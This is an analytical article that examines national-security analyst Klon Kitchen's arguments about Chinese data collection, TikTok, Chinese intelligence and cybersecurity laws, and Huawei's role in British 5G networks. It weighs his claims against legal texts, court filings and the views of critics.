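# Klon Kitchen on US–China technology competition, TikTok and data security

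## Kitchen's career and his account of China's technology strategy

Klon Kitchen is an American national-security analyst and former intelligence officer who writes mostly about technology. Since 2019 he has argued that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) uses Chinese companies to gather foreign data, and that the United States should shut those companies out of its market. His usual examples are TikTok, the video app built by Beijing-based ByteDance, and Huawei, which makes telecom equipment. His argument rests on a broader view of the US–China rivalry: that technology decides who has influence in the world, and that this technology depends on data.

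Kitchen entered government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He told The Bill Walton Show (2019), an interview programme, that the Defense Department recruited him to help find terrorist leaders and that the work took him to Afghanistan and Pakistan. He stayed in intelligence for about 15 years. According to *Klon Kitchen*, a profile from George Mason University's National Security Institute, he was the Defense Intelligence Agency's lead analyst on al-Qaeda's senior leadership and later worked on cyber strategy at the National Counterterrorism Center. He then advised Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska, on national security, and helped create the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up to design a national cyber strategy.

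The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, hired Kitchen in 2018 and put him in charge of its new Center for Technology Policy on 11 May 2020. It is unclear exactly when he moved to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, but the latest commentary on his old Heritage page is from 18 December 2020, and he was a senior fellow at AEI by March 2022. On 2 February 2023 Beacon Global Strategies (2023), which advises clients on geopolitical risk, announced that he had joined as a managing director to run its technology policy practice. He kept a nonresident post at AEI.

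Author notes don't reliably show where Kitchen worked when he wrote a piece. *Deep Dive*, his early 2021 article in The Dispatch, now carries a note with his Beacon title, which he took two years later, while Lawfare's *Klon Kitchen* still lists him at AEI. This matters a little because Beacon sells advice to technology companies. The interview, article and essay discussed below all predate his job there.

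### A rival inside the American economy

Bill Walton interviewed Kitchen in early November 2019, the week Kitchen testified to senators about TikTok. An edited transcript, *The Growing Threat of China, and How US Should Respond* (Walton, 2019), came out on 13 December. Walton asked how China compared with other hostile states in cyberspace. Kitchen said that Russia, Iran and North Korea were all dangerous, but that China was different because it was a "systemic peer competitor", a rival on America's own scale, and because its economy was tied to the American one. He said those ties meant that any response would involve "hard choices".

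By 2019 this view was close to official doctrine. A Carnegie Endowment study of US rules on Chinese technology (2025) puts China's emergence as the main strategic rival first among the causes of American concern about data, and cites the national security strategies of both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Kitchen stands out less for holding this view than for how far he would go in response.

Kitchen illustrated how economic ties can turn into pressure with a dispute from a month earlier. In October 2019 Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, posted a message supporting the protesters in Hong Kong. Morey soon deleted it, but Chinese state television still dropped the NBA's preseason games. Kitchen concluded that access to the Chinese market now shaped what American coaches and managers could say, how films portrayed China, and which services companies would offer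 to Americans. The case supports his claim that Beijing will use commercial leverage for political ends, but it has nothing to do with data or technology.

Kitchen said that every nation wants influence and that China's leaders had concluded, correctly in his view, that they would have to dominate technology, and ten industries in particular. He did not list the ten, but he presumably meant the sectors in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that Beijing published in 2015. Those sectors include robotics, aerospace, electric vehicles and biomedicine. Kitchen did not object to a prosperous China, but he considered its ambition a threat because Beijing wanted to displace the United States instead of prospering beside it.

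In Kitchen's account, Chinese industry lagged for decades, and stealing American designs let it skip slow research and testing. By 2019, he said, Chinese companies were "legitimately innovating on their own" and depended on theft much less, though it continued. He also said that an Obama-era agreement with Beijing had made no meaningful difference to the theft, which is too categorical. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen steeply. But the fall began in 2014, before the two presidents made the agreement in September 2015, and US officials later accused Beijing of breaking it.

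The interview's central idea is civil-military fusion, Beijing's policy of joining civilian industry and research to military and state aims. American strategists also count economics as an instrument of national power, alongside diplomacy, information and military force, but Kitchen saw something new in the standing partnership between the Chinese government and Chinese industry. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, illustrates the policy by describing how the Strategic Support Force, then the Chinese military's cyber arm, could call on civilian data centres and on militias of technically skilled people from telecom firms, cybersecurity companies and universities. That is good evidence that the state can mobilise civilian resources. Kitchen went further and agreed with Walton that the Party controls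 all significant Chinese companies "by design". The power to mobilise some companies does not establish day-to-day control of every one, and how far a company could refuse an order is a separate question about Chinese law.

Kitchen told Walton that the United States should not "try to out China" Beijing with its own version of fusion, because the policy violated American beliefs about how an economy should work. He wanted Washington to adopt policies that rolled the practice back. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2020) published a commentary arguing that Washington was copying Beijing. American firms had long complained that Beijing pressed them to give trade secrets to local partners in exchange for access to the Chinese market. Now Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and American companies stood to take it over.

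How well Kitchen's position holds up depends on what counts as copying China. He never proposed that Washington direct private companies to serve the state, and at a 2022 panel in Arizona he warned against giving freedom away in the name of security (Chamber Business News, *As threats grow, experts assess government and private sector preparation for cyberattacks*). But he came to want Chinese companies kept out of the American market until the CCP changed its behaviour. That makes market access depend on political terms, which is what he had complained about in the basketball case. He could fairly reply that the American terms address a security threat while Beijing's punished speech, but that would still concede that both governments use the same method.

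Kitchen was also more measured in the interview than in his shorter statements. He warned against imagining China as "10-feet-tall and bulletproof", according to the transcript published by The Daily Signal, then Heritage's news site. He thought its system of government had serious weaknesses and that neither its success nor American failure was guaranteed. He called China a threat because it had intentions, capabilities and plans that fitted together.

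### Why the Party wants data

Kitchen gave his fullest answer to this question in an essay for The Dispatch, a conservative online outlet that had just taken over his newsletter. He wrote it in late March 2022. In it he mentions a panel at Arizona State University the week before, which Chamber Business News dates to 21 March.

Kitchen argues that the CCP wants geopolitical influence and believes it will depend on technologies such as artificial intelligence, robotics and biotechnology. Because Chinese companies could not develop these alone, he says, the Party fused government and industry and let both benefit from coercive economic policy and espionage. He sees data theft as a core part of this arrangement, supporting the goals of economic growth, control at home and power abroad.

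The words of China's leader, Xi Jinping, give the premise some support. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that Xi had said early in his rule that whoever controls big data technologies would have "the upper hand". The quotation appears in *Protecting Americans’ Private Information from Hostile Foreign Powers* (2022), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Beijing. It shows that Xi values data, but not whose data Beijing wants or how it means to get it.

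Of the three goals Kitchen attributes to Beijing, only power abroad gives a direct reason to want personal data on Americans. He explains that goal least, in a few lines about espionage supporting China's arms industry, diplomacy and trade practices. Under economic growth, he cites the size of the two countries' technology sectors (about $2.3 trillion a year in the United States before the pandemic, nearly 12 percent of GDP, and over $630 billion in Chinese electronics and technology sales in 2019) and concludes that Beijing needs intellectual property and trade secrets. Those are company secrets, not personal data such as an American teenager's viewing history. Under control at home, his evidence concerns data about people in China.

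Kitchen argues that one person's records are worth little, but that records on hundreds of millions of people allow insights that no single file could. In his 2021 article, first published in *The National Interest* and republished by The Dispatch, he wrote that for two decades Beijing had habitually collected whatever data it could and worked out the uses later. This is plausible, and intelligence services elsewhere have done the same, but it is very hard to test. If it is true, every dataset is a target, and the lack of any known use for the data is not evidence against the claim.

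### Surveillance at home: Xinjiang and social credit

Kitchen's strongest example of data as a tool of control is Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. He describes near-total surveillance in which police search and copy phones, residents must install government monitoring software, and the state knows people's messages, medical details, spending and family contacts, often with help from leading Chinese technology companies. Independent research supports the main points of his account. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app used by Xinjiang police and found that it fed a central system, which flagged people for investigation for things as ordinary as using too much electricity.

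Kitchen's account of social credit is much weaker. He describes a score for each citizen that rises when they advance the Party's priorities, bringing easier travel and better public services. Unapproved behaviour lowers the score, until the person may be unable to apply for certain jobs or leave their hometown. Researchers who read the underlying rules have found no such national score. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reported in 2021 that "social credit" was a loose label for many separate schemes, and that most of the activity concerned companies' compliance with regulations.

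The popular picture probably comes from two real practices. Some cities have run points schemes. In Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points, gained more for good conduct and lost them for bad. These schemes were local, and their effects were mostly mild. A harsher measure is the blacklist China's supreme court keeps of people who have defied court judgments, typically over unpaid debts. They cannot buy tickets for flights or high-speed trains and cannot hold certain posts. Kitchen is therefore right that the state restricts travel and work, but wrong that it does so through a single number measuring loyalty to the Party. The scheme also uses records that Chinese courts and agencies already hold, so it is a poor explanation for why the CCP would want data on Americans.

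### Three routes, and the breaches

Kitchen says the CCP gets data from open sources, including what is for sale, and through state espionage and theft by companies.

Data brokers, which compile and sell personal data from many sources, hold much of the open material. Kitchen quotes figures that the Federal Trade Commission published in 2014: one broker held 3,000 pieces of information on nearly every American consumer, and another added three billion records to its databases each month. He points out that anyone can buy or steal such data.

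Kitchen gives two examples of data theft. In a breach revealed in 2015, hackers took the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and employment details of more than 78 million customers of the health insurer Anthem. In 2017, hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax and exposed what Kitchen calls critical information on hundreds of millions of people. As an example of state espionage, he cites the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, which was also revealed in 2015. He gives no figure for it, but OPM said the intruders had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

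Kitchen writes that "China" broke into Anthem and that "suspected" Chinese hackers hit Equifax. The court record has it the other way round:

| Breach | What US prosecutors have charged | Link to the Chinese state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equifax | Four members of the Chinese military, in February 2020 | Alleged in the indictment |
| Anthem | Two members of a hacking group based in China, in May 2019 | Not alleged in the indictment |
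| OPM | Nobody, for the theft itself | Asserted by officials, never put to a court |

Kitchen wrote two years after the Equifax charges, which covered about 145 million Americans, so his "suspected" was too cautious and his "hundreds of millions" too high. William Barr, then attorney general, had also attributed the Anthem and OPM thefts to China when he announced the Equifax case. But a statement at a press conference is weaker than an indictment, which is itself an accusation that no jury has tested. Beijing denied the Equifax charges.

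Even with the labels corrected, the three cases are good evidence that China seeks personal data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission likewise found that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, targets personally identifiable information along with political and economic secrets. Kitchen also cites Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who said in early 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology and opened a new one about every 12 hours. These figures give little indication of how many investigations ended in proof.

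The Anthem, Equifax and OPM breaches give less support to Kitchen's claim that Chinese companies are also a channel for collecting data. The intruders came in from outside and did not need a Chinese app or network supplier, so shutting every Chinese company out of the American market would not have stopped them. For this claim, Kitchen relies on his third route, corporate theft, citing Huawei's record on intellectual property and Chinese laws that he reads as obliging companies to collect for the state.

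### Suspicion of people and suspicion of companies

Some critics object to the whole framing. In *Old Scripts, New Platforms* (2026), Daniel Jang, a judicial law clerk, and Ndjuoh MehChu, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argue that the campaign against TikTok revived an American habit of treating Asians as "perpetual foreigners" who remain loyal to an ancestral country however long their families have lived in the United States. They trace the habit from the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 through the wartime internment of Japanese Americans to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022.

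The China Initiative is Jang and MehChu's most useful example, because it shows how concern about a government can become suspicion of individuals. *MIT Technology Review* reviewed the cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. The Justice Department closed the programme in February 2022. The official who closed it said he had found no bias in its decisions, but accepted that the programme had created a damaging perception of bias. Jang and MehChu are less convincing when they extend the argument to Washington's refusal to let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, which owed much to domestic politics. They also concede that people and firms with ties to the Chinese party-state have stolen trade secrets.

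In the Walton interview, Kitchen said Chinese leaders understand their nation "to extend to every individual Chinese", wherever that person lives, and expect each one to act accordingly. Walton brought up the 350,000 Chinese students then in the United States and suggested that Beijing saw them as part of the Chinese state. "That's how the government would have them understand themselves," Kitchen answered. When Walton added that surveillance would let Beijing enforce this, Kitchen agreed that it would within China. He said enforcement was "somewhat" constrained in the United States, though Chinese intelligence was very active there.

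Kitchen attributed the demand for loyalty to Beijing and did not say that Chinese people abroad meet it. This differs from the stereotype Jang and MehChu describe, in which the loyalty belongs to the people themselves. His remedies also apply to companies and investors, and he asked for no measures against students or emigrants. But he did little to develop this distinction. He called the demand a "cultural expectation", which blurs the line between a government's policy and a people's character, and he did not estimate how many people abroad comply, willingly or under threat. The exchange probably did little to change the mind of a listener who already suspected those 350,000 students.

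## TikTok and the claim that Chinese companies cannot withhold data

Kitchen argues that TikTok's promises cannot protect its users, even if its managers make them sincerely. He reasons that the app collects a great deal of data about its users and that ByteDance must obey Chinese law, which gives the state access to the data Chinese companies hold. ByteDance owned the whole business until a new joint venture took over the American part in January 2026.

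Kitchen moves between two separate claims about state access. There is good evidence for the first, that Beijing can order a company to hand over data. The evidence is much weaker for the second, that Beijing already has the data and does not need to ask.

### What the laws require

Kitchen relies on three Chinese laws:

| Law | What it requires | What Kitchen takes from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Law (2015) | "Secure and controllable" core network technology and important information systems; help for the security agencies from citizens and organisations | Networks in China must be completely open to the CCP |
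| Cybersecurity Law (2016) | Technical support from network operators to the police and state security agencies | Companies must build their networks so that the state has unfettered access |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Support from all organisations and citizens for state intelligence work | Beijing will exploit any data that Chinese companies hold on Chinese servers |

Kitchen infers the most from the phrase "secure and controllable". Chinese officials generally use it for technology that a foreign supplier cannot tamper with or cut off, and it does not by itself open a network to the police. The Cybersecurity Law better supports his argument. The Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* (2024), a brief from a Washington research group that shares his view of the app, cites Article 28, which obliges network operators to assist the security agencies, and Article 69, which sets penalties.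 But being required to assist investigators is different from having to build a network they can enter at will.

The National Intelligence Law is the best textual support for Kitchen's claim. *TikTok*, a long study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, quotes Article 7, which requires everyone to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". The study includes the article's qualifier, "in accordance with law", which Kitchen left out when he quoted Article 7 to senators. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help, and Article 28 lets the authorities detain or prosecute people who refuse. The Jamestown Foundation went further than Kitchen and described Article 7 as a ban on withholding data, although the article does not mention withholding data.

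Those missing words would matter more if a Chinese company could go to an independent court. In 2016 Apple publicly fought an FBI demand to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. ByteDance has no comparable way to fight Chinese intelligence, and DFRLab gives examples of what happens to executives who displease the Party. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months in 2020 after criticising the authorities. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had to apologise publicly for content that offended "socialist core values".

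Kitchen also says that the CCP applies these laws to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Article 10 of the National Intelligence Law lets the intelligence agencies work "domestically and abroad", which DFRLab reads as a power to compel help against foreign targets. But the article covers where the agencies may operate and doesn't specify which companies must obey them. This may not matter much in practice, because ByteDance's managers and engineers in Beijing are subject to Chinese law anyway. The main question is how much American data they can access.

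### The claim about January 2020

Kitchen made his most sweeping statement about Chinese law in *Cybersecurity Threats to Corporate and Personal Data*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 5 November 2019. He wrote that from January 2020 all companies operating in China would have to give the government access to every byte on their networks, and that encryption that kept the state out would become illegal. There would be "No confidential data. No trade secrets. No exemptions" (Kitchen, 2019). The statement did not mention TikTok.

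He attributed this to "a new Chinese cybersecurity law" but did not name it, and none of his footnotes supports the passage. The likely source is Harris Sliwoski's *China’s New Cybersecurity Program*, a law-firm blog post from September 2019 by Steve Dickinson, an American lawyer with long experience of China. Dickinson wrote, in nearly the same words as Kitchen, that private or encrypted messages, trade secrets and confidential data would disappear. Kitchen may have found the claim second-hand, since other writers soon repeated it. One of them, Moody (2019), added the caveat in *The Ultimate Aim Of China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law Is Now Clear* that Beijing enforced its internet rules unevenly.

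Dickinson predicted that the Ministry of Public Security would use its control of communications to take whatever it wanted. The prediction was based on two developments. The ministry was extending a scheme for grading and inspecting computer networks, and a new Foreign Investment Law, in force from 1 January 2020, would end the special status that foreign companies had used to defend their private networks. Neither measure contained an article abolishing confidential data.

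Another law that took effect on the same day, the Cryptography Law, suggests the opposite. China's legislature adopted it ten days before Kitchen testified. Article 8 of the official English text, China Daily's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), lets citizens and companies use commercial encryption to protect information that is not a state secret. Article 21 forbids officials to force the transfer of encryption technology. Article 31 sets up random inspections but bars inspectors from demanding source code and requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. The law also requires encryption in some cases, and regulators can fine operators of critical infrastructure up to one million yuan if they persist in not using it.

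Lawyers who advise foreign companies mostly read the law as loosening restrictions. Covington's *China Enacts Encryption Law*, published on Inside Privacy, concluded that it seemed to remove most earlier restrictions on foreign encryption products, though it left much to later regulations. Steptoe's *The New Chinese Encryption Regime* expected that businesses could use encryption relatively freely if they did not touch on state security. The State Council, China's cabinet, revised the detailed rules in April 2023, and commercial encryption remained legal and regulated.

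In *China's new cryptography law*, Dickinson called the protection for source code a distraction, because most good encryption uses published methods. Secrecy depends on the key, and the law does not mention keys, so he concluded that inspectors would take them. He is right that keys are the weak point, and Apple's experience shows why this matters. In 2018 it moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a data centre run by a state-owned company and began keeping the keys in China. But the law's failure to mention keys does not mean that companies must surrender them all.

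The state has other ways to get at encrypted data. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) noted that the Cybersecurity Law has a decryption provision, which the Chinese press compared to British and Australian laws. The comparison is too favorable to Beijing, whose agencies face far less outside scrutiny. A year after Kitchen's testimony, Jones Day's *New Chinese Cybersecurity and Data Privacy Requirements* (2020) still warned clients about officials' broad powers to investigate company IT systems.

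A company in China can lawfully keep data encrypted, but it cannot count on keeping it from a security agency determined to get it. Kitchen had made a much stronger claim to senators, and he did not correct it. In his early-2021 article, written when the Cryptography Law had been in force for more than a year, he said Beijing had made such encryption illegal "early last year".

### One hundred million sensors

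Kitchen made his best-known comparison on *60 Minutes* in November 2020. In the CBS News transcript, *Is TikTok a harmless app or a threat to U.S. security?*, he asks viewers to imagine a news report that China has placed 100 million sensors around the United States. Each sensor would collect the name, home address, list of friends and viewing history from the phone of anyone who walked past. He says this is "precisely what TikTok is."

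The number is fair, since CBS reported that the app was on 100 million American devices. The rest of Kitchen's comparison to hidden sensors is less fair. A hidden sensor collects data from strangers, while TikTok collects mostly from people who installed it (and from some who did not, through the contact lists that users share). More importantly, China places the sensors in Kitchen's comparison, so it assumes the disputed point that the data goes to the Chinese state.

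Kitchen argues that data is most valuable in bulk, and likens Beijing's data collection to making a mosaic from a "thousand grains of sand". Kara Frederick, a former intelligence analyst who appeared on the same programme, said that today's teenagers will grow up, and that a hostile state could combine their TikTok data with other datasets. For example, an intelligence service that already holds stolen American personnel files could look for the same people in TikTok's records.

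The phrase originally described how Beijing supposedly relied on crowds of students and business travellers who each brought home a little information. Peter Mattis, a specialist on Chinese intelligence, argued in 2012 that this idea was a poor guide to how China's professional intelligence services work. Kitchen's argument about large datasets does not depend on the phrase.

### Three company assurances

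On the same programme, Vanessa Pappas, then TikTok's interim chief executive, offered three assurances that Kitchen disputed in The Dispatch a few months later. He said that the telecom suppliers Huawei and ZTE and the drone maker DJI defended themselves in similar ways.

Pappas said that TikTok "wouldn't be the 100th place" to look for information about somebody. Kitchen calls this a dodge, because a source can be useful without being complete. He notes that TikTok's terms allow it to collect "keystroke patterns and rhythms", and suggests that combining these with viewing history could reveal passwords or even the text of emails.

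That last suggestion goes too far, because phone operating systems normally stop one app from watching what a person types in another, such as an email app. Researchers at Berkeley did show in 2001 that the timing of keystrokes could make some passwords much quicker to guess. But the risk is to what people type inside TikTok. In August 2022 the security researcher Felix Krause found that when users opened a web page within the iPhone app, TikTok added code that could register every key they pressed, including when they entered passwords and card numbers. TikTok confirmed that the code existed and said it used it only for debugging. Krause's test could not show whether TikTok recorded or sent any of the keystrokes. A 2021 technical study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found no overtly malicious behaviour in the app.

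**American data stays in America.** Pappas said that TikTok stored US data in the United States, with a backup in Singapore. Kitchen replies that companies often define "US data" narrowly, as names, addresses and the like, and leave out anonymised data that anyone can trace back to a person. His example is location history. Suppose somebody has the movements of 200,000 phones in one city, with no names attached, and wants to know who carries phone 4471:

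| Where phone 4471 goes | Phones that still fit |
| --- | --- |
| Anywhere in the city | 200,000 |
| A block of flats on Mill Street, most nights | 120 |
| Lincoln High School, weekdays from 8 to 4 | 3 |
| A church on Oak Avenue, Sunday mornings | 1 |

The school's staff page and the public property records probably supply the person's name, which then links them to everything else in the file, including the Thursday visits to a cancer clinic. These figures are invented, but Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues reported in 2013 that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95 percent of people in a dataset of 1.5 million mobile-phone users.

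The example fits a data broker better than it fits TikTok, because it requires fairly exact locations. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told Congress in March 2023 that no version of the app released since August 2020 had collected GPS data from American users. TikTok still had their IP addresses, which usually give a rough location.

Kitchen's other reply is that the location of the servers hardly matters. He wrote that engineers in China did most of the work of building and maintaining the app, and that they needed a steady flow of user data to fix faults and develop features. He called this access a "digital doorway" that existed wherever the data was stored. A company can limit this access by giving engineers masked or artificial data and having local staff handle the rest. In early 2021, outsiders could not tell whether TikTok had done so.

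TikTok says China has never asked it for data. Pappas promised "an emphatic, 'No'" if it did, and said TikTok would publish any request in its transparency report. Kitchen answers that the state doesn't need to ask because it has access by law, but this relies on his mistaken account of the 2020 rules. A better answer is that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law also requires people to keep the intelligence secrets they learn, so anyone in Beijing who received such a request could not lawfully tell Pappas about it.

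### What came out about access from China

In June 2022, evidence came out that staff in China had access to US user data. Emily Baker-White of BuzzFeed News obtained recordings of more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, in which employees described engineers in China opening the data between September 2021 and January 2022. "Everything is seen in China," one of them said. TikTok then told senators that staff in China could reach American data, subject to security controls. It was already working on Project Texas, a plan to move that data to servers run by the American company Oracle and restrict who could open it. Kitchen had been right about the access from China more than a year before the recordings came out.

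In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees in China and the United States had looked up the IP addresses of journalists, including Baker-White and a *Financial Times* reporter, to see whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff suspected of leaking. ByteDance dismissed four people. The episode shows that the company's controls failed and that even rough location data is useful to someone with a particular target. But the employees were trying to find leakers on the company's behalf, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state was involved.

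In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission reached a similar finding about access. It fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could open European users' data without adequate safeguards against Chinese law. TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store such data in China, then admitted that it had found some there. The company said the Chinese government had never asked it for European users' data and that it had never supplied any.

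The evidence that TikTok data was transferred to the Chinese state is much weaker. The Jamestown Foundation states as fact that TikTok data helped to identify protesters in Hong Kong. Its source is an allegation by Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance executive, in a California lawsuit over his dismissal. Yu said that a Party committee inside the company had used special access to follow the protesters in 2018. ByteDance denied the allegation.

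The US government had the most reason to produce such proof during its court defense of PAFACA, the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok. In July 2024 filings, the Justice Department said that employees had sent sensitive data about American users through Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, and that the data was then stored on servers in China where ByteDance staff could open it. The public filings included no instance of the company passing American data to the Chinese government. The department redacted long passages, so the public record may be incomplete, but its public argument was about what Beijing could do.

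### Which steps the critics dispute

James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is as suspicious of Beijing as Kitchen is. He accepts that China collects Americans' data, but in CSIS's *TikTok and National Security* he says there is no evidence that it has found a way to benefit from it. He thinks TikTok's users are a poor pool for recruiting American agents. He worries about the software because people who install the app accept updates from a Chinese company, and a later update could carry malicious code. He also rejects Kitchen's conclusion that safeguards cannot work. He faults Project Texas for letting TikTok police itself and wants outsiders with security clearances to check the code and the data flows.

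Lewis is probably too confident that China has gained nothing. *Foreign Policy* reported in December 2020, citing former US officials, that Chinese intelligence had used stolen data to identify CIA officers in Africa and Europe. That supports Kitchen's view that combined datasets are valuable, though the data came from hacking, not an entertainment app.

Milton Mueller and Karim Farhat, of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, dispute more of the argument in *TikTok and US national security*. They say the data has espionage value only when it comes from people close to national security who use the app carelessly. They add that Beijing needs no legal power over ByteDance, because anyone can gather what users post in public. They also describe ByteDance as a commercial company that split its Chinese business from its foreign one to sell abroad. Its parent company is in the Cayman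 Islands, and at the time Western investors held three of its five board seats.

Mueller and Farhat disagree with the Jamestown Foundation about the "golden share", a 1 percent stake that state-linked investors bought in 2021. The Jamestown Foundation says the stake lets an official influence ByteDance and TikTok's algorithm. Mueller and Farhat reply that the stake and its board seat are in the subsidiary that runs Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and that this subsidiary has no control over TikTok. They are more convincing on the corporate structure, but a government with legal power over the engineers does not need a board seat. Their argument about public posts has a larger flaw, because viewing histories and IP addresses are not public, and the employees who tracked the journalists needed inside access to get them.

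DFRLab grants Kitchen the most. It agrees that TikTok collects a lot of data, that Beijing's power to compel Chinese companies is unusual and that little would stop it from using the app. But it disputes how much this adds to the data China can already get. It found that TikTok's collection is at the higher end of normal for social media, and that the data "pales in comparison" to what China already gets by hacking and could legally buy from American data brokers. It found no evidence that the Chinese state systematically uses TikTok, but asks how anyone outside the company would know.

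This is the hardest objection for Kitchen, because he emphasizes data brokers himself. He can answer that Beijing may want TikTok's data as well, and that a live feed from an app provides information that an old stolen file cannot. That is a reason to worry about TikTok, but it does not make TikTok the main way data leaks.

### Data before influence

Many of TikTok's opponents worry at least as much about what the app shows people as about the data it collects. Frederick's 2023 paper for the Heritage Foundation discusses influence operations alongside data collection and accuses the app of "laundering" pro-CCP narratives to Americans. The Jamestown Foundation's main concern is mass manipulation of opinion. Some research supports this worry. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025) compared what new accounts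 saw on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube about subjects sensitive to the CCP, and found less critical material on TikTok. Such a comparison cannot easily show whether the difference comes from an order from Beijing, the company's own caution or its users' tastes.

Kitchen says little about this. His *60 Minutes* remarks and his article on the assurances are entirely about data. His AEI colleagues put keystrokes and data collection in the title of their podcast interview with him. In their notes for the rerun, AEI's *ICYMI* (2023), the hosts write that the app "directly feeds" data to the Chinese government, which is more than anyone has shown.

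The emphasis on data made his case easier to defend. TikTok did not deny that it collected data, whereas proving manipulation would require evidence about a secret algorithm. In the 2024 litigation, the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that Beijing had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The concern about data also raises fewer free-speech problems, and the Supreme Court relied on it when it upheld PAFACA in January 2025.

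## Huawei and the security of telecom networks

Kitchen made much the same argument about Huawei as about ByteDance, but Huawei has less direct access to user data. TikTok collects data from its users, while Huawei sells equipment to phone companies, which own the networks and hold the customer records. Huawei would have to get into a phone company's network before it could pass those records to Beijing.

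### What a supplier can reach

A supplier of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, sells a phone company equipment and the software that runs it, then usually provides updates and repairs for years. A mobile network has two main parts:

| Part | What it does | What a hostile supplier might do there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio access network | Connects phones by radio, through antennas and base stations | Read unprotected traffic passing through its base stations, or cut off coverage in an area |
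| Core | Checks who each subscriber is, keeps track of phones, and routes calls and data | Record who contacts whom and where they are, or stop service across the whole network |

The core of the network is the better target for a spy because it handles every subscriber. Radio equipment is also a risk, because the encryption between a phone and the network normally ends at the base station. Equipment there could read anything that an app or website has not encrypted separately, though most apps and websites now encrypt their traffic.

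In 2020, Paul, Irvine and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde warned a parliamentary committee against thinking only about spying. They wrote in *Written evidence submitted by the University of Strathclyde* that a state with power over a supplier could shut down a mobile network before or during a war, though they thought this unlikely in the short term. Britain could not fall back on 4G if this happened, because 4G and 5G equipment depend on each other.

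### The letter to Britain

On 28 January 2020, Boris Johnson's government gave Huawei a limited role in Britain's 5G networks. The day before, Kitchen and Gardiner (2020) had warned in a Heritage Foundation statement that Britain would be "allowing the foxes to build the henhouse". They called Huawei state-owned, but the company says its employees own it through a trade union committee. Two American academics, Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke, argued in 2019 that if this was a normal Chinese union, which answers to the Communist Party, the state might in effect own Huawei.

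Kitchen responded to the decision the same day with an open letter in *The Telegraph*, *Dear Britain, Trusting Huawei Is a Terrible Mistake* (Kitchen, 2020). He asks whether British intelligence would like the chance to build and manage China's telecom networks. "Of course they would," he answers, because the data would help Britain understand and shape a rival. He then asks why Britain would give China the same chance.

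The question is fair about motive, since any intelligence service would want that position. But Britain had offered less than the question implies. Huawei would supply some of the radio equipment, and British companies would still manage the networks.

Kitchen's second argument is that the threat would remain even if engineers made the Chinese equipment completely secure. He says Chinese law treats everything that touches a Chinese company's networks as "Chinese information", which the company must make available to the intelligence services.

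This goes further than Kitchen's Senate testimony less than three months earlier, in which he applied the National Intelligence Law to data on servers in China. The law has no category of "Chinese information" that covers data abroad. A British operator that buys Huawei antennas still owns its network and has no duty to obey Chinese intelligence.

Chinese law can oblige Huawei to help, but Huawei can only hand over data it can access. The legal claim therefore depends on the technical question that Kitchen had set aside, which is whether engineers can keep Huawei from accessing the data.

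Real networks are rarely that secure. A supplier's engineers may see customer data while they fix faults, and some operators pay a supplier to run part of the network for them. In 2021 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that an internal study from 2010 had found that Huawei staff could have listened to calls on the network of KPN, a Dutch operator. KPN said it had never found that Huawei had done so. Beijing could also order Huawei to hide a flaw in a software update, and this is a better reason to worry about Chinese law than the one in Kitchen's letter, because it would give the intelligence services access that Huawei did not previously have.

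### Britain's plan to manage the risk

Ian Levy, technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that British officials had "never 'trusted'" Huawei and had always treated it as high-risk. To limit the damage the company could do, the government barred it from the network core and from sensitive sites. It also capped Huawei's share of the access network at 35 percent so that no operator would depend on it too heavily.

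Britain also had an unusual source of information, an evaluation centre that Huawei opened in Oxfordshire in 2010. Security-cleared staff there examined the company's products, supervised by British officials. The centre's oversight board reported in March 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. In one product the centre had found 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, some of them with known flaws. Kitchen cited this report to senators as evidence of Britain's doubts. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed bad engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. Such defects are still dangerous, because hackers with no tie to the Chinese state can exploit them and inspectors will struggle to tell deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

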